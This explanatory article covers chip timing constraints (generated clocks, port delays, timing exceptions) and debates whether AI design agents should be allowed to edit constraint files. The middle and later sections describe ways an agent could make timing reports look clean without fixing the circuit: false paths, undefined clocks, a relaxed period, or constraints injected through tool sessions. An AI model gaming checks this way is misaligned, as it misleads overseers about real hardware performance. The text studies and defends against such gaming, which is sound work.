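Both registers in the example path share a clock, so their source latencies cancel and changing the latency doesn't affect the slack unless an engineer gives separate early and late values. With an early latency of 0.20 ns and a late latency of 0.25 ns, the setup check uses the late value for the launching register and the early value for the capturing register, which lowers the slack to −0.15 ns. If someone swaps the two values, the slack rises to −0.05 ns. Microchip warns that a late value below the early one makes the analysis optimistic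 and possibly incorrect.

Latency also matters when a path runs from one clock to another. If `dst` had its own clock, adding 0.10 ns to that clock's latency would clear the violation. That constraint would be correct if the hardware delayed the clock. Otherwise, it would give the path time that it doesn't have. In an example from VLSIDA, a delay-locked loop (a circuit that shifts a clock in time) moves a 2 ns clock by a quarter of a cycle, and the file declares the shift as 0.5 ns of latency. Engineers can also delay a clock deliberately to help a slow path, which LibreLane lists among the standard optimisations. This changes the circuit, so paths that start at the delayed register start later.

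### Generated clocks

Many blocks derive further clocks from the one that enters them. A register that inverts its own output on every rising edge produces a clock at half the frequency:

```
always @(posedge clk) clk_div2 <= ~clk_div2;
```

The constraint file has to describe the result:

```
create_generated_clock -name clk_div2 -source [get_ports clk] \
    -divide_by 2 [get_pins clk_div2_reg/Q]
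```

The line contains no period. AMD's *About Generated Clocks* (2025) explains that the engineer describes how the circuit transforms the master clock, and the tool works out the rest. With `clk` at 1.00 ns, `clk_div2` has a period of 2.00 ns. An edit to the master clock's period therefore changes every clock derived from it. In one of VLSIDA's examples, a PLL multiplies the frequency of a 50 ns reference clock by eight, which gives a period of 6.25 ns. Changing the reference period to 55 ns would relax the multiplied clock to 6.875 ns without any edit to the line that defines the multiplied clock.

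If the second line is missing, the analyser may have no clock for the registers that `clk_div2` drives. Verilog to Routing does not analyse paths to or from a clock that the file does not define. The registers at the ends of those paths become unconstrained endpoints, which get no timing check. If 300 registers run on `clk_div2` and 12 of them are failing endpoints, deleting the second line removes all 12 violations and leaves all 300 registers unchecked. Deleting `create_clock` too would leave the block with no deadlines and therefore no violations.

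Intel's *Setting Timing Constraints* tells users to define the clocks first, because other timing constraints are defined relative to them. Deleting a clock can therefore also remove the port delays and exceptions that refer to it.

Adding a missing clock can make the report worse. Altera's *Why does the Timing Analyzer report an unconstrained clock* (2026) describes a flash-memory interface in which the analyser reported a signal as an unconstrained clock. Adding a `create_generated_clock` line removed that message but introduced setup violations, because the software inferred zero time between launch and capture. No logic can meet that requirement, so the violations don't show that the circuit was slow. Altera found no reliable workaround in the constraint file and fixed the problem in a later version of the software. Until then, an engineer judged only on negative slack would have had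 a better result by leaving the clock undefined.

A generated clock can also be defined incorrectly. Suppose two clocks each divide a 1.00 ns master by two, and one is the inverse of the other. The first rises at 0.00, 2.00 and 4.00 ns, and the second at 1.00, 3.00 and 5.00 ns. `src` runs on the first and `dst` on the second, so the signal has 1.00 ns and the slack is −0.10 ns, as in the original example. If the second clock's definition omits the option `-invert`, the analyser treats both clocks as rising together and moves the capture edge from 1.00 to 2.00 ns, which raises the slack to +0.90 ns. A multicycle exception would give the same slack, but a search for exceptions would not find this error.

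Such mistakes are easier to make in circuits that select among several clocks. In *GLS Shift Over Through Timing Constraint Verification*, Telang, Sharma and colleagues describe a case from their work at Samsung and Cadence, a maker of chip design tools. The constraint file did not define two generated clocks behind a chain of multiplexers. The select signal was constant at 0, so the tool should have measured the delay against Phase1Clk, but it used Phase2Clk. The engineers noticed the error in simulation waveforms.

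Some engineers define a derived clock with `create_clock`, as if it had no master. All its registers then have a clock and the period can be correct, but the tool loses the delay between the two clocks. *STA Concept 7*, a set of study notes from Eternal Learning, lists the automatic inclusion of source latency as a big advantage of generated clocks. Suppose the divided clock rises 0.15 ns after its master. A path from the divided clock back to the master then starts 0.15 ns late. If the analyser takes the new clock's latency as zero, it overstates the slack by 0.15 ns, which is more than enough to hide the example violation.

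When the logic that produces a clock is hard to follow, AMD's *User-Defined Generated Clocks* recommends the most conservative definition. A register's output divides its clock by at least two, so the engineer should declare a division by two. If the circuit divides by four, the tools will aim for a tighter target than necessary. If the engineer declares four and the circuit divides by two, the timing analysis allows every path on that clock twice the time it actually has.

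Engineers can test most of these claims, though not the clock period, against the circuit. The RTL shows whether a divider divides by two or four and whether it inverts the clock, so a correction to a generated clock is easier to justify than a correction to its master clock.

### Input and output delays

A block also has paths that begin at an input port or end at an output port. LibreLane explains that these are ordinary register-to-register paths with one or both registers outside the block. The port delays represent the part of the path outside the block. An input delay is the time from the clock edge until the signal reaches the port. An output delay is the time the signal still needs after it leaves the block.

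On a circuit board, the input delay is a sum of known parts. In an example from the FPGA maker Lattice, the sending chip takes 7 ns to produce its output after the clock edge, the board wiring adds 8 ns and clock skew adds 1 ns, so the input delay is 16 ns. With a clock period of 20 ns, the signal arrives at least 4 ns before the next edge. A faster sending chip or shorter wiring would be a good reason to reduce the input delay.

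If a neighbouring block inside the chip doesn't exist yet, the designers divide the clock cycle between the blocks in advance and record the split in the port delays. The requirements document that Krishna and colleagues gave their design agent includes such a split. It sets the clock rate at 1.6 GHz, and the agent must assume that inputs are valid 70% into the cycle and make outputs valid 20% into it.

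At 1.6 GHz, the period is 625 ps. An input that becomes valid at 70% arrives after 437.5 ps, so that is the input delay. The block has the remaining 187.5 ps, less the setup time of the receiving register and the uncertainty. An output has to be valid after 125 ps, which must cover the clock-to-output delay of the sending register and any logic behind it. The other 500 ps belong to the receiving block and form the output delay. With picoseconds as the unit of time, the file could contain:

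```
set period 625
create_clock -name clk -period $period [get_ports clk]
set_input_delay  [expr 0.7 * $period] -clock clk $data_inputs
set_output_delay [expr 0.8 * $period] -clock clk $data_outputs
```

An SDC file does not have to state its units (Synopsys, 2009). If a tool reads a clock period of 625 as nanoseconds, it will time the processor at 1.6 MHz, and nearly every path will pass.

With an input delay of zero, the analyser treats the signal as arriving at the port at the clock edge. The block then appears to have the whole 625 ps clock period, although 437.5 ps of it is allotted to the neighbouring block. An output delay of zero likewise adds 500 ps that is allotted to the receiving block.

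Leaving out an input or output delay removes the corresponding port paths from the analysis in tools such as Verilog to Routing. AMD tells designers to omit their own port constraints during baselining, an early pass that concentrates on timing inside the chip, and to ignore the resulting warnings. Leaving them out after that stage is an error. For a finished file, AMD wants a clock on every active clock pin, a requirement at every active endpoint and a delay on every active port. An input delay of zero meets the last condition as well as one of 437.5 ps does, so a file can be complete and still contain the wrong delays.

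The agreement in the requirements document covers only the latest arrival. The hold check also depends on the earliest, because an input that changes too soon after the clock edge can overwrite the value a register is still storing. The lines above give neither `-max` nor `-min`, so Verilog to Routing applies the same number to both checks. The hold check would then use 437.5 ps as the earliest arrival, although a fast path in the neighbour might change an input after 40 ps. The University of Southampton example avoids this by setting separate input delays of 2.0 ns for the latest arrival and 0.1 ns for the earliest.

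Port constraints also describe the electrical load that an output must drive, which VLSIDA sets to 0.05 pF. The load can matter as much as the output delay. In a table of gate delays from WPI, increasing the load 25-fold raises one AND gate's delay from 0.22 to 2.96 ns. An output path that narrowly fails may therefore pass if someone declares a lighter load, even if the output delay stays the same.

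### A longer period with the same port delays

The processor from that project met timing at 1.48 GHz, a period of 675.7 ps. Port delays written as percentages of the period, as in the file above, change with it, but delays written as 437.5 and 500 stay fixed.

| | 1.6 GHz | 1.48 GHz, delays unchanged | 1.48 GHz, percentages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period (ps) | 625 | 675.7 | 675.7 |
| Input delay (ps) | 437.5 | 437.5 | 473.0 |
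| Input valid at | 70% | 65% | 70% |
| Left for the block's input path (ps) | 187.5 | 238.2 | 202.7 |
| Output delay (ps) | 500 | 500 | 540.6 |
| Output valid at | 20% | 26% | 20% |
| Left for the block's output path (ps) | 125 | 175.7 | 135.1 |

If the period increases from 625 ps to 675.7 ps and the input and output delays stay the same, the block gets all of the extra 50.7 ps on every port path. Its inputs are valid at 65% of the cycle instead of 70%, and its outputs may be valid as late as 26%. An input path gains 35.5 ps over what the percentages allow, and an output path gains 40.6 ps. The same shift occurs if the file keeps the 625 ps period and someone calculates the 675.7 ps period from the negative slack.

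Whether this is wrong depends on what the percentages stood for. If the neighbour's logic takes 437.5 ps at any clock rate, the fixed number is correct. If the neighbour's designers are counting on 70% of the final clock cycle, the fixed number leaves them less time than they planned for. The results table in Krishna and colleagues' paper lists the benchmark score, area, clock rate and manufacturing process, but no port delays, so the 1.48 GHz alone does not establish that the interface requirements held. The company says it will publish the code and the scripts needed to rebuild the layout, so readers should be able to check.

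### Errors that appear when blocks are joined

Suppose a path from an input port of this processor to its first register needs 300 ps, including setup time and uncertainty. With the correct input delay, it has 187.5 ps and fails by 112.5 ps. With an input delay of zero, it has 625 ps and passes by 325 ps. The neighbour drives the port after 437.5 ps, as agreed, and its own report is clean too.

When the two blocks come together on the chip, the analyser can follow the whole path from the register in one block to the register in the other. The path takes 437.5 + 300 = 737.5 ps and fails by 112.5 ps, the same violation that the edit removed. The violation may be larger if the tools rebuilt the block with the zero delay in place, because the block's part of the path could then have grown to 625 ps, making the joined path 437.5 ps late.

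Until that point, no analysis of either block covers the complete path. The error can stay hidden afterwards too. If the neighbour happens to deliver its signal after 200 ps, the joined path takes 500 ps and works, so the wrong input delay goes unnoticed until someone changes the neighbour.

Repairs at this stage are expensive because at least one block with a finished layout has to change. Krishna and colleagues call a last-minute RTL change, made to meet timing or fix a bug just before manufacture, the most expensive and painful part of chip design. Such a change undoes earlier work and can introduce new bugs, so designers sometimes set tighter constraints on a block than the agreement requires. For example, an input delay of 460 ps instead of the agreed 437.5 ps leaves 22.5 ps in reserve for the assembled chip. Returning to 437.5 ps later is a legitimate way to clear a small violation.

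When the blocks are joined and the whole chip is analyzed, real paths replace the delays specified at internal ports. The analysis still uses the delays specified at the chip's own pins but does not check them, because they depend on the circuit board and the surrounding chips.

### Numbers that only a specification can justify

Two copies of the processor with the same RTL, gates and layout can need different input delays. The correct value is 437.5 ps if a neighboring block delivers the signals that late, but 60 ps if they arrive then directly from registers at the processor's boundary. An engineer therefore cannot determine the input delay by examining the processor alone.

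The RTL doesn't determine the clock period either. The example circuit computes the same function at 909 MHz as at 1 GHz. The 1 GHz target comes from a product specification or, as with USB, a published standard. An enable signal in the RTL can justify a multicycle exception, and a divider can justify a generated clock, but the justification for a clock target or a port delay must come from outside the block. For a port delay, it is the agreement with whoever designs the other side. Changing the delay from 70% to 65% of the cycle is legitimate if both sides agree and the neighbour's output delay changes from 30% to 35%.

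The specification has to contain the number. Krishna and colleagues found that their requirements had to be tight and measurable. When they included a limit of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, the agent counted cycles in its own tests to make sure it met the limit. Without that requirement, it sometimes produced a processor that handled branches significantly worse. If the specification had left out the 70%, the agent would have had to choose an input delay itself, and a small one makes timing closure easier.

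## The case for denying the agent write access to constraints

An agent that can choose its own input delay can close timing by choosing a small one. The strictest safeguard is to have a person, or a program outside the agent's control, write the constraint file. The agent may read the file but has to clear every violation by changing the circuit.

### Why the agent should not control the check

Even an honest agent can introduce wrong timing exceptions, because a design loop keeps whichever edits improve the report. Suppose an agent that can edit both the RTL and the constraints proposes 90 RTL changes, nine of which clear a violation. It also proposes ten timing exceptions, all of which clear a violation, though only two are valid. The loop keeps 19 edits, and eight of them (42%) are wrong exceptions, although these made up only 8% of the proposals. If the circuit is harder to repair and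 only three of the RTL changes work, the share rises to 62%.

Fixed constraints also let software check everything the agent submits. An equivalence checker compares the new RTL's behaviour with the original's, and STA measures the delay. A timing exception adds a claim about the circuit that neither program tests. AMD's *Adding False Path Constraints* (2025) warns that it is usually difficult to prove that a path works without being timed, even with simulation tools, and advises against false paths unless someone has assessed the risk. It seems unwise to leave that judgement to an agent whose score improves when it exempts a path.

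Some scoring rules strengthen the temptation. In Xilinx's *Agentic FPGA Backend Optimization Competition*, a contest at the FPL 2026 conference, each design earns

score = α − 0.1αβ − 0.1αγ

where α is the gain in clock frequency in MHz, β the language-model cost in dollars and γ the runtime in hours. A gain of 50 MHz that costs $2 and takes three hours scores 25. The same gain for ten cents in six minutes scores 49. Adding one exception is about as cheap and quick as an edit can be. The rules reject a design if its routing is incomplete or its simulated behaviour diverges, but a false path need not cause either. The score is therefore safe only if the organisers measure frequency under constraints that the agent could not have changed.

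Contests for conventional software already work this way. Entrants in the 2026 contest at ISPD, a symposium on physical chip design, write programs that resize gates and insert buffers. The organisers supply the SDC file as an input, and the programs return only the modified gates, their placement and a list of changes.

### Whether agents have loosened constraints

There seems to be no documented case of a design agent secretly loosening a timing constraint. The absence of such cases is weak evidence of good behaviour, because the field is young and the published experiments mostly hold the constraints fixed or do not report what the agent did to them.

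The closest warning in chip design comes from Yu and colleagues, whose agent passed every task in its RTL benchmarks. They point out that an agent that sees every log and failure trace can fit its RTL to the visible tests instead of the specification, and that benchmarks for RTL agents generally can't detect this. They report no instance of this, but their loop stops revising a design once it passes. On tasks that asked for simulation inputs, the pass rate reached 100% while the inputs exercised an average of 97.9% of each design.

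Research on other kinds of agent gives more reason for concern. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys cases in which a model raises its measured score without doing the intended task. One of its four categories, "environment-level exploitation", covers agents that interfere with the tests, logs or tools others use to judge their work. The survey lists rewritten tests as a typical pattern and coding agents as a typical setting. Declaring a false path on a real violation would belong in the same category, but the survey does not show how often chip-design agents would do this.

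At least one system edits constraints openly. *Toward Intelligent Static Timing Analysis Agents* (Elsayed, 2026) presents TimingLLM, which reads a timing report, classifies the cause of each violation and fills in a template to produce an SDC fix. It draws on 234 constraint patterns and 1,523 records of earlier fixes. On 12 FPGA designs with 658 violations, its fixes reduced the WNS violation by 56% on average.

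That figure does not show whether the fixes were right, because declaring every failing path false would score 100%. The presentation reports how accurately the system classifies violations and how much the slack improves, but it describes no test of whether the new constraints match the circuit, which a timing report cannot show. Elsayed names incorrect SDC constraints as a risk of general-purpose language models and offers the stored patterns as the remedy. The patterns may well help, but a multicycle pattern that was valid in one design can be wrong in another that has the same structure but a different enable.

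### TicTacBench: a timing test with fixed constraints

TicTacBench puts the strict view into practice. Wang and colleagues define each task as a set of six inputs, x = (r, e, c, v, q, m):

- r is the original RTL, which fails timing.
- e is the implementation environment, including the cell library, the tool settings and the combinations of temperature, voltage and process that the analysis covers.
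- c is the constraint file.
- v is the material for the equivalence check.
- q is the set of timing reports on the original design.
- m holds any other requirements of the task.

The agent has three tools, which compile the RTL, check equivalence and run STA before layout. Its only output is a new RTL design r′, which has to meet timing under the same e and c, so editing any other file in its workspace would not change the result.

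The benchmark limits how many times the agent can run static timing analysis (STA) and never lets it run STA after layout. When the agent submits its RTL, the evaluator first checks that the new design behaves like the old one. It then repeats synthesis, placement, routing and timing analysis in a clean environment, so any tool settings or cached results the agent left behind have no effect.

Wang and colleagues chose 25 designs from a pool of 90 and derived five more tasks in which the new design may take a stated number of extra clock cycles to produce its result. In those five, the equivalence checker shifts the outputs by the permitted number of cycles and rejects any other change in latency. This closes a loophole, because adding a register in the middle of a slow path almost always helps timing but delays the result.

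In more than 300 runs with eight language models, the GPT-5.4 agent had the highest closure rate, at 53.3%. Agents built on Kimi K2.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro closed about 40% of the tasks, and the MiniMax M2.7 agent closed 23.3%. Written instructions based on the observed failures raised the GPT-5.4 agent's rate to 56.7% and the MiniMax agent's to 36.7%.

Fixing a timing violation in the circuit itself can take a lot of work. On a pipelined 8-bit multiplier, the worst attempt still added four 16-bit numbers in a single stage and missed the deadline by 1.73 ns. Only the GPT-5.4 agent met timing, by moving registers into the middle of the addition so that each stage added only two numbers. Repairs also increased area, and the average product of area and effective clock period got worse for every model, by between 2.5% and 11.9%. A false-path constraint would have cleared the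 1.73 ns violation without changing the circuit, using the same single line that clears a violation of 0.01 ns.

Wang and colleagues also studied why agents failed. They saved 240 complete runs, used a language model to compare each failed run with a successful one on the same task, and grouped the differences into six categories. In 46.9% of the failures, for example, the agent missed at least one change to the design's architecture that the successful run had made. All six categories concern skill, and none covers attempts to alter the constraints or the tools. However, they were looking for reasons why the circuit stayed slow, so they could easily have missed an agent that edited its own copy of the SDC file. The saved runs include every tool call, so searching them for such edits would be an easy first study.

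TicTacBench's design ensures that a high score reflects a faster circuit, but it also prevents the benchmark from measuring honesty. An agent that would declare false paths at the first opportunity gets the same score as one that never would. The benchmark also doesn't reward recognising a valid exception. All its tasks are single modules with at most one clock, so the mistakes engineers make with clock groups and generated clocks rarely arise.

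### LATCH: limits on what the agent can run

In LATCH, the deterministic software that measures timing also carries out and checks every change the agent proposes to the FPGA layout. Gu and colleagues compared three levels of control on 16 designs with seven language models, which gave 112 trials at each level. The agent had one attempt per trial.

| What the agent supplies | Trials that passed all checks | Trials that improved timing | Median gain among passing trials |
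|---|---|---|---|
| A choice among nine recipes written by engineers | 110 (98.2%) | 91 | 3.2% |
| Individual placement, routing or optimisation commands | 80 (71.4%) | 67 | 3.4% |
| A procedure that first selects its own targets | 20 (17.9%) | 2 | 0% |

These pass rates measure reliability rather than honesty. The agents failed mostly because they could not write a working procedure, and nothing in the rates suggests that they tried to mislead the evaluator. At the third level, 87 of the 112 trials never produced an executable proposal of the required kind. Every physically valid layout also passed the functional check, which compared its outputs with the original's in five simulation runs of 200 input vectors each.

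LATCH's checks caught one false success. A recipe had left a design only partly placed, but the timing report showed positive slack and a gain of 105 MHz. The software rejected the result because the layout was incomplete. The agent had chosen a recipe that did not work on that design, and no constraint had changed. An evaluator that checked only slack would have recorded the 105 MHz gain as the best result for that circuit, although the largest valid gain was 22 MHz.

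The software also measures timing again on the design's target clock, instead of using a summary of all its clocks. Suppose the target clock has a period of 2 ns and a WNS of −0.2 ns, while a slower clock has a WNS of −1.0 ns. The correct effective period is 2.2 ns. Subtracting the summary's WNS of −1.0 ns from the target period would give 3.0 ns, which is not the effective period of either clock.

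At the two freer levels, the agent specifies its commands in Tcl, the scripting language of most chip design tools, and the software accepts only commands on an approved list. Gu and colleagues do not say whether that list includes constraint commands such as `create_clock` or `set_false_path`. They write that all three levels use the same fixed set of commands and that performance depends on changes to the physical layout, which suggests that the list excludes constraint commands. If it includes them, the measurement method has to be able to detect any misuse.

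### What the effective clock period can and cannot catch

Both projects judge speed by the effective period, which is the constrained period minus WNS, so relaxing the clock doesn't make a design look faster. The example path needs 1.10 ns, including setup time and uncertainty, so its slack is the period T minus 1.10 ns. Its effective period is T − (T − 1.10) = 1.10 ns, whatever T is in the constraint file.

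Other edits do not cancel out. The following table shows the effects of several on the example block, whose three failing endpoints have slacks of −0.10, −0.04 and −0.02 ns.

| Change | Period (ns) | WNS (ns) | Effective period (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | − 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Clock period raised to 1.10 ns | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Worst path made 0.10 ns faster | 1.00 | − 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Worst path declared false | 1.00 | − 0.04 | 1.04 |
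| Clock uncertainty deleted | 1.00 | − 0.05 | 1.05 |
| All three paths repaired | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| All three paths declared false | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Marking the failing path as false gives the same figure as repairing it, because WNS excludes false paths. A wrong multicycle path or a loosened maximum delay has the same effect, as does an input delay of zero if the worst path starts at a port. The metric therefore protects against one kind of constraint edit but not most others.

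TicTacBench counts positive slack as zero, so raising the example clock to 1.20 ns gives an effective period of 1.20 ns and makes the circuit look slower than it is. LATCH includes positive slack, which gives 1.20 − 0.10 = 1.10 ns. This measures the circuit more accurately after a clock change, but it also keeps rewarding exceptions once the report is clean, because the calculated frequency rises each time someone exempts the slowest remaining path.

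Even for clock changes, the cancellation works only if the period and the WNS come from the same analysis. If a script takes the period of 1.00 ns from the original file and the WNS of zero from a run at 1.10 ns, it reports an effective period of 1.00 ns and counts the relaxed clock as a full repair.

The cancellation also assumes that the worst path is allowed only one cycle. Suppose instead that the worst path has a valid two-cycle exception and needs 2.10 ns. At a period of 1.00 ns, its slack is −0.10 ns, so the effective period is 1.10 ns. At 1.05 ns, its slack is zero and the effective period is 1.05 ns, although the circuit has not changed. This matters little for TicTacBench's small single-clock designs but could matter on a larger chip.

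The effective period is still useful when the target changes for a good reason. In *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (2026), an agent develops a timing-repair strategy for the OpenROAD tools to improve quality of results (QoR). The experiment used target periods that were 15% shorter for most designs and 50% shorter for one, to make timing harder for the optimiser to meet. The paper reports both the target and effective periods, so readers can see how much faster the circuits became without mistaking the harder target for a slower result.

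Measuring every candidate under the original constraints closes the blind spot directly. *PACT* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that, like LATCH, improves finished FPGA layouts. It reports all timing under the original clock and timing exceptions, so adding a false path has no effect on the score. One of the system's actions temporarily tightens the clock to push the tools harder, but the result counts only if it improves timing under the original clock.

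On 35 layouts, PACT raised the maximum frequency by an average of 22.3%. An agent built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, averaged 9.8% without being restricted to PACT's fixed set of actions. This is some evidence that tight limits do not necessarily make an agent less effective, but the comparison does not isolate their effect because PACT also has a library of expert repairs.

### Protecting the whole analysis

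Making the constraint file read-only does not guarantee that the constraints stay fixed. The lines of an SDC file are Tcl commands, so an agent with access to the timing tool's command line can enter `set_false_path` there without changing the file. For FPGAs, Lin and colleagues explain that a checkpoint, the file in which AMD's Vivado software saves a finished layout, contains the constraints as well as the gates and wires. An agent that can save a checkpoint may therefore save altered constraints with it. The final analysis has to start in a fresh session, load a trusted copy of the constraints and discard any that came with the design.

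The delay model needs the same protection. The OpenROAD project's agent added a choice between an accurate model of wire resistance and capacitance and a faster, approximate one. This makes sense during optimisation, when speed matters. But in the final timing analysis, a model that underestimates wire delay would improve the slack, just as a relaxed clock would. This is a good reason for TicTacBench to keep the environment e fixed as well as the constraints c.

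An agent can also take paths out of the analysis by editing only the RTL. Suppose the registers `src` and `dst` share an enable that is high every second cycle, but the constraint file has no multicycle exception, so the path between them fails by 0.10 ns. The agent removes the enable and drives both registers from a clock at half the frequency, which it creates with a new register in the RTL. The constraint file does not define this clock, so in a tool that skips undefined clocks, both registers lose their timing checks and the violation disappears. Losing the check between them is harmless because that path has two cycles. But the paths from the rest of the block into `src` and from `dst` to the rest of the block may have only one cycle, and they also go unchecked.

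An equivalence checker that ignores delay might accept this rewrite, because the registers still change in the same cycles. To catch it, the evaluator would need to compare the number of endpoints analysed before and after, and list any that no constraint reaches. Wang and colleagues report WNS, cell count and power for each submission, but not the number of endpoints. This omission probably matters little for their tasks, but it would matter in a large design with many clocks.

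The agent can still have a scratch copy of the constraints to change freely during optimisation, provided that another program runs the final analysis with the protected copy. If the agent declares a real path false in the scratch copy, the tools may let that path become slower, and the final report will then show a larger violation. This removes most of the agent's incentive to make such an edit.

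### When the fixed file is wrong

The main objection is that the protected file may contain mistakes. The first timing item in Intel's *Device Design Guidelines* (2025), a checklist for engineers, is to make sure that the constraints are complete and accurate, including all clock signals and port delays. Any errors that engineers miss in that step stay in the protected file.

If the constraint file lacks a valid timing exception, an agent that cannot add one has to speed up a path that is already fast enough. The area that TicTacBench's agents added in their repairs gives a rough idea of how much chip area this could waste. The agent might also fail to speed up the path, leaving an engineer to discover, perhaps days later, that no repair was necessary.

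A missing clock is more dangerous because an agent working through a list of violations has no reason to look at the unchecked paths. If the agent does notice the missing clock, write protection prevents it from adding one.

The timing target can be arbitrary. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, RTLLM, for setting a clock period of 0.1 ns (10 GHz) so that every design fails. The largest design in the LATCH experiments starts with a WNS of −19.162 ns against a period that works out at about 1.6 ns. The best run more than doubled its clock frequency, from 48.2 to 97.5 MHz, and still left a violation of 8.7 ns. Such targets are adequate for comparing agents by the frequency they reach. In a product, an agent required to make the report clean against such a target would have an impossible task, and the constraint file would be the right thing to change.

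Supporters of fixed constraints can reply that the agent could request a change without having the power to make it. It would submit the proposed line, the paths it affects, and why the circuit or the specification justifies it. A person or a checking program would then decide, and the old constraints would apply until they did. In the missing-clock case, the agent could report that 300 registers have no clock and propose a clock definition.

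This answers much of the objection, but the reviewer now has to make the difficult decision. A reviewer who sees only the timing report and the agent's explanation has no independent evidence and may approve whatever sounds plausible. Each request also takes time to review, which matters if the file is missing hundreds of valid exceptions. The reply is strongest for the clock period and port delays, because they come from a specification that someone else already controls. It is weaker for exceptions that describe the circuit, because an agent that has just traced the path through the RTL may know more about it than the reviewer.

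### An experiment that would measure tampering

An experiment could show whether agents misuse write access to constraints, but it would have to grant that access, which TicTacBench denies. The researchers would start with blocks whose correct constraints they know and keep a reference copy hidden from the agent. The agent would receive a writable copy and a timing report with three kinds of violation.

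| Violation | How the researchers create it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Real and repairable | Put slow logic on a path that the circuit uses every cycle, with a known faster version | Change the RTL |
| Real and not repairable | Require a memory whose access time is longer than the clock period | Report that the target is out of reach |
| Apparent | Give the path two cycles with an enable, and leave the exception out of the writable copy | Add the exception |

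Without the apparent violations, an agent that never touched the constraints would get a perfect score, and the experiment would reward excessive caution. The violations that no repair can fix put the most pressure on the agent, because only a wrong constraint can make the report clean.

The evaluator would run STA twice on each submitted circuit, once with the agent's constraints and once with the hidden reference. If the example path shows a slack of zero in the first run and −0.10 ns in the second, the agent has changed the check instead of the circuit. If both runs are clean, the agent has repaired the circuit. If the first run fails but the second passes, the agent has missed a valid exception. This follows Yu and colleagues' advice to let agents see diagnostic feedback while they work but keep the final scoring hidden.

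The reference must stay valid after the agent changes the design. If the agent renames a register or splits a path in two, an exception in the reference may match nothing, or may match a path that should not be exempted. The researchers could forbid changes to the registers at both ends of each planted path, or update the reference by hand for every submission. Forbidding the changes is simpler but rules out some good repairs, including the one that closed timing in the multiplier task.

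A wrong exception could still be an honest mistake. To check, the researchers could show the same model the same circuit in a separate session, with no violation and no score at stake, and ask how many cycles the path has. If the model answers "two" there as well, it has misread the RTL, and the remedy is better analysis. If it answers "one" but declares a two-cycle path when the report is failing, it has favored a clean report over its own reading of the circuit, and the remedy is to restrict its write access to the constraints.

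The wording of the task would matter too. Researchers could tell one group of agents to remove all violations, and another to make the block run at 1 GHz and report any path that cannot run that fast. A third group could have read-only constraints and a way to request changes. If the third group closed as many violations under the hidden reference as the others, write access would not have helped in these tasks.

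The number of tasks limits how much a result with no tampering can show. If a model made no wrong edits on TicTacBench's 30 tasks, and the tasks were independent, its true rate of tampering could still be almost 10% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take about 300 tasks with no wrong edits.

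## The case for letting the agent write constraints

A protected constraint file has to be right before the agent starts work, but for a new design, some of the constraints can't be written that early. A person can take a processor's clock period and port delays from its specification. But timing exceptions refer to registers by name, and registers only get names when someone writes the RTL. A multicycle exception for a multiplier also can't be written until someone decides how many cycles the multiplier takes.

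The argument for write access is that constraints are part of the design, so whoever changes the RTL should change them too. Suppose an agent needs a multiplier in a block with a 1.00 ns clock, and the block uses a product only every second cycle. A large, fast multiplier takes 0.80 ns. A smaller one takes 1.60 ns and has an enable on the registers at both ends. The example path's clock-to-output delay, setup time and uncertainty bring the smaller one's total to 1.78 ns, so its slack is +0.22 ns with a two-cycle exception and −0.78 ns without one. Both would work on the chip, but only the large one can pass timing if the constraint file is frozen. Whoever froze the file has ruled out the smaller design, probably without knowing it was an option.

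In their advice to designers, chip makers treat editing the RTL and editing the constraints as one job. AMD's *Timing Closure* (2025) tells designers to repeat synthesis with improved RTL, constraints and tool options. AMD's *Reviewing Timing Constraints* warns that bad constraints lead to long compile times, hardware failures and problems with the maximum clock frequency.

Writing constraints by hand is also slow. *Toward Effective Utilization of Timing Exceptions in Design Optimization* (Jeong, Kahng and Kang, University of California, San Diego, 2010) calls manual work on exceptions time-consuming and "always error-prone". It notes that a large chip's sign-off constraint file can contain many thousands of lines of exceptions.

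Language models look well suited to the task. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (2026), a perspective article on chip design software (electronic design automation, or EDA), lists constraint files among the structured texts that these models handle well. It also warns that generated designs can look valid in early checks and fail physical checks later. A wrong timing exception is worse, because the later timing check reads the same exception and skips the path again.

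### How much exceptions help the tools

The case for letting the agent write constraints assumes that valid timing exceptions save area and effort. Jeong, Kahng and Kang tested this assumption on the commercial optimisation tools of their time, without a language model, and got mixed results.

Their first circuit was a 4-bit ripple-carry adder, which passes a carry from each bit to the next. They exempted three paths that end at the final carry output and ran three tools with and without the exemption.

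| Tool | WNS without exceptions (ns) | WNS with exceptions (ns) | Area without (µm²) | Area with (µm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design Compiler | − 0.040 | 0.000 | 244.8 | 196.9 |
| SOC Encounter | − 0.059 | − 0.035 | 226.4 | 233.3 |
| Astro | − 0.253 | − 0.136 | 212.4 | 209.2 |

Slack improved in all three tools. In the best case, one tool also met timing on the adder with 20% less area, while the other two changed the area by 3% or less. Multicycle exceptions gave the same figures as false paths, so the wider exemption of a false path brought no further benefit.

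However, Jeong and colleagues chose the three paths arbitrarily, and signals can travel along such paths in a ripple-carry adder. For example, adding 0001 to 1111 sends a carry from the first bit to the last. The experiment therefore measured what an optimiser gains from any exception, valid or not. It is weak evidence for the value of valid exceptions, and it shows that an agent judged on slack and area would gain just as much from invalid ones.

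The form of the exception mattered more than its type. When the same exceptions also named intermediate pins with `-through`, the WNS in Design Compiler fell to −0.540 ns, far worse than with no exceptions. The tools preserve any pin an exception names, so they cannot restructure the logic around it. Without the `-through` points, the optimiser replaced separate AND and OR gates in the carry path with a combined gate and an inverter.

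Jeong and colleagues then used a commercial tool to extract 10,000 genuine false paths from each of four larger circuits, and applied them during optimisation after placement.

| Circuit | Cells | WNS with none (ns) | WNS with 10,000 (ns) | Runtime with none (min) | Runtime with 10,000 (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption | 26,000 | − 0.242 | − 0.244 | 9.5 | 87.5 |
| JPEG encoder | 70,000 | − 0.174 | − 0.207 | 17.7 | 113.9 |
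| Load-store unit | 26,000 | − 0.095 | − 0.091 | 2.8 | 25.5 |
| Integer execution unit | 22,000 | − 0.127 | − 0.147 | 3.4 | 54.3 |

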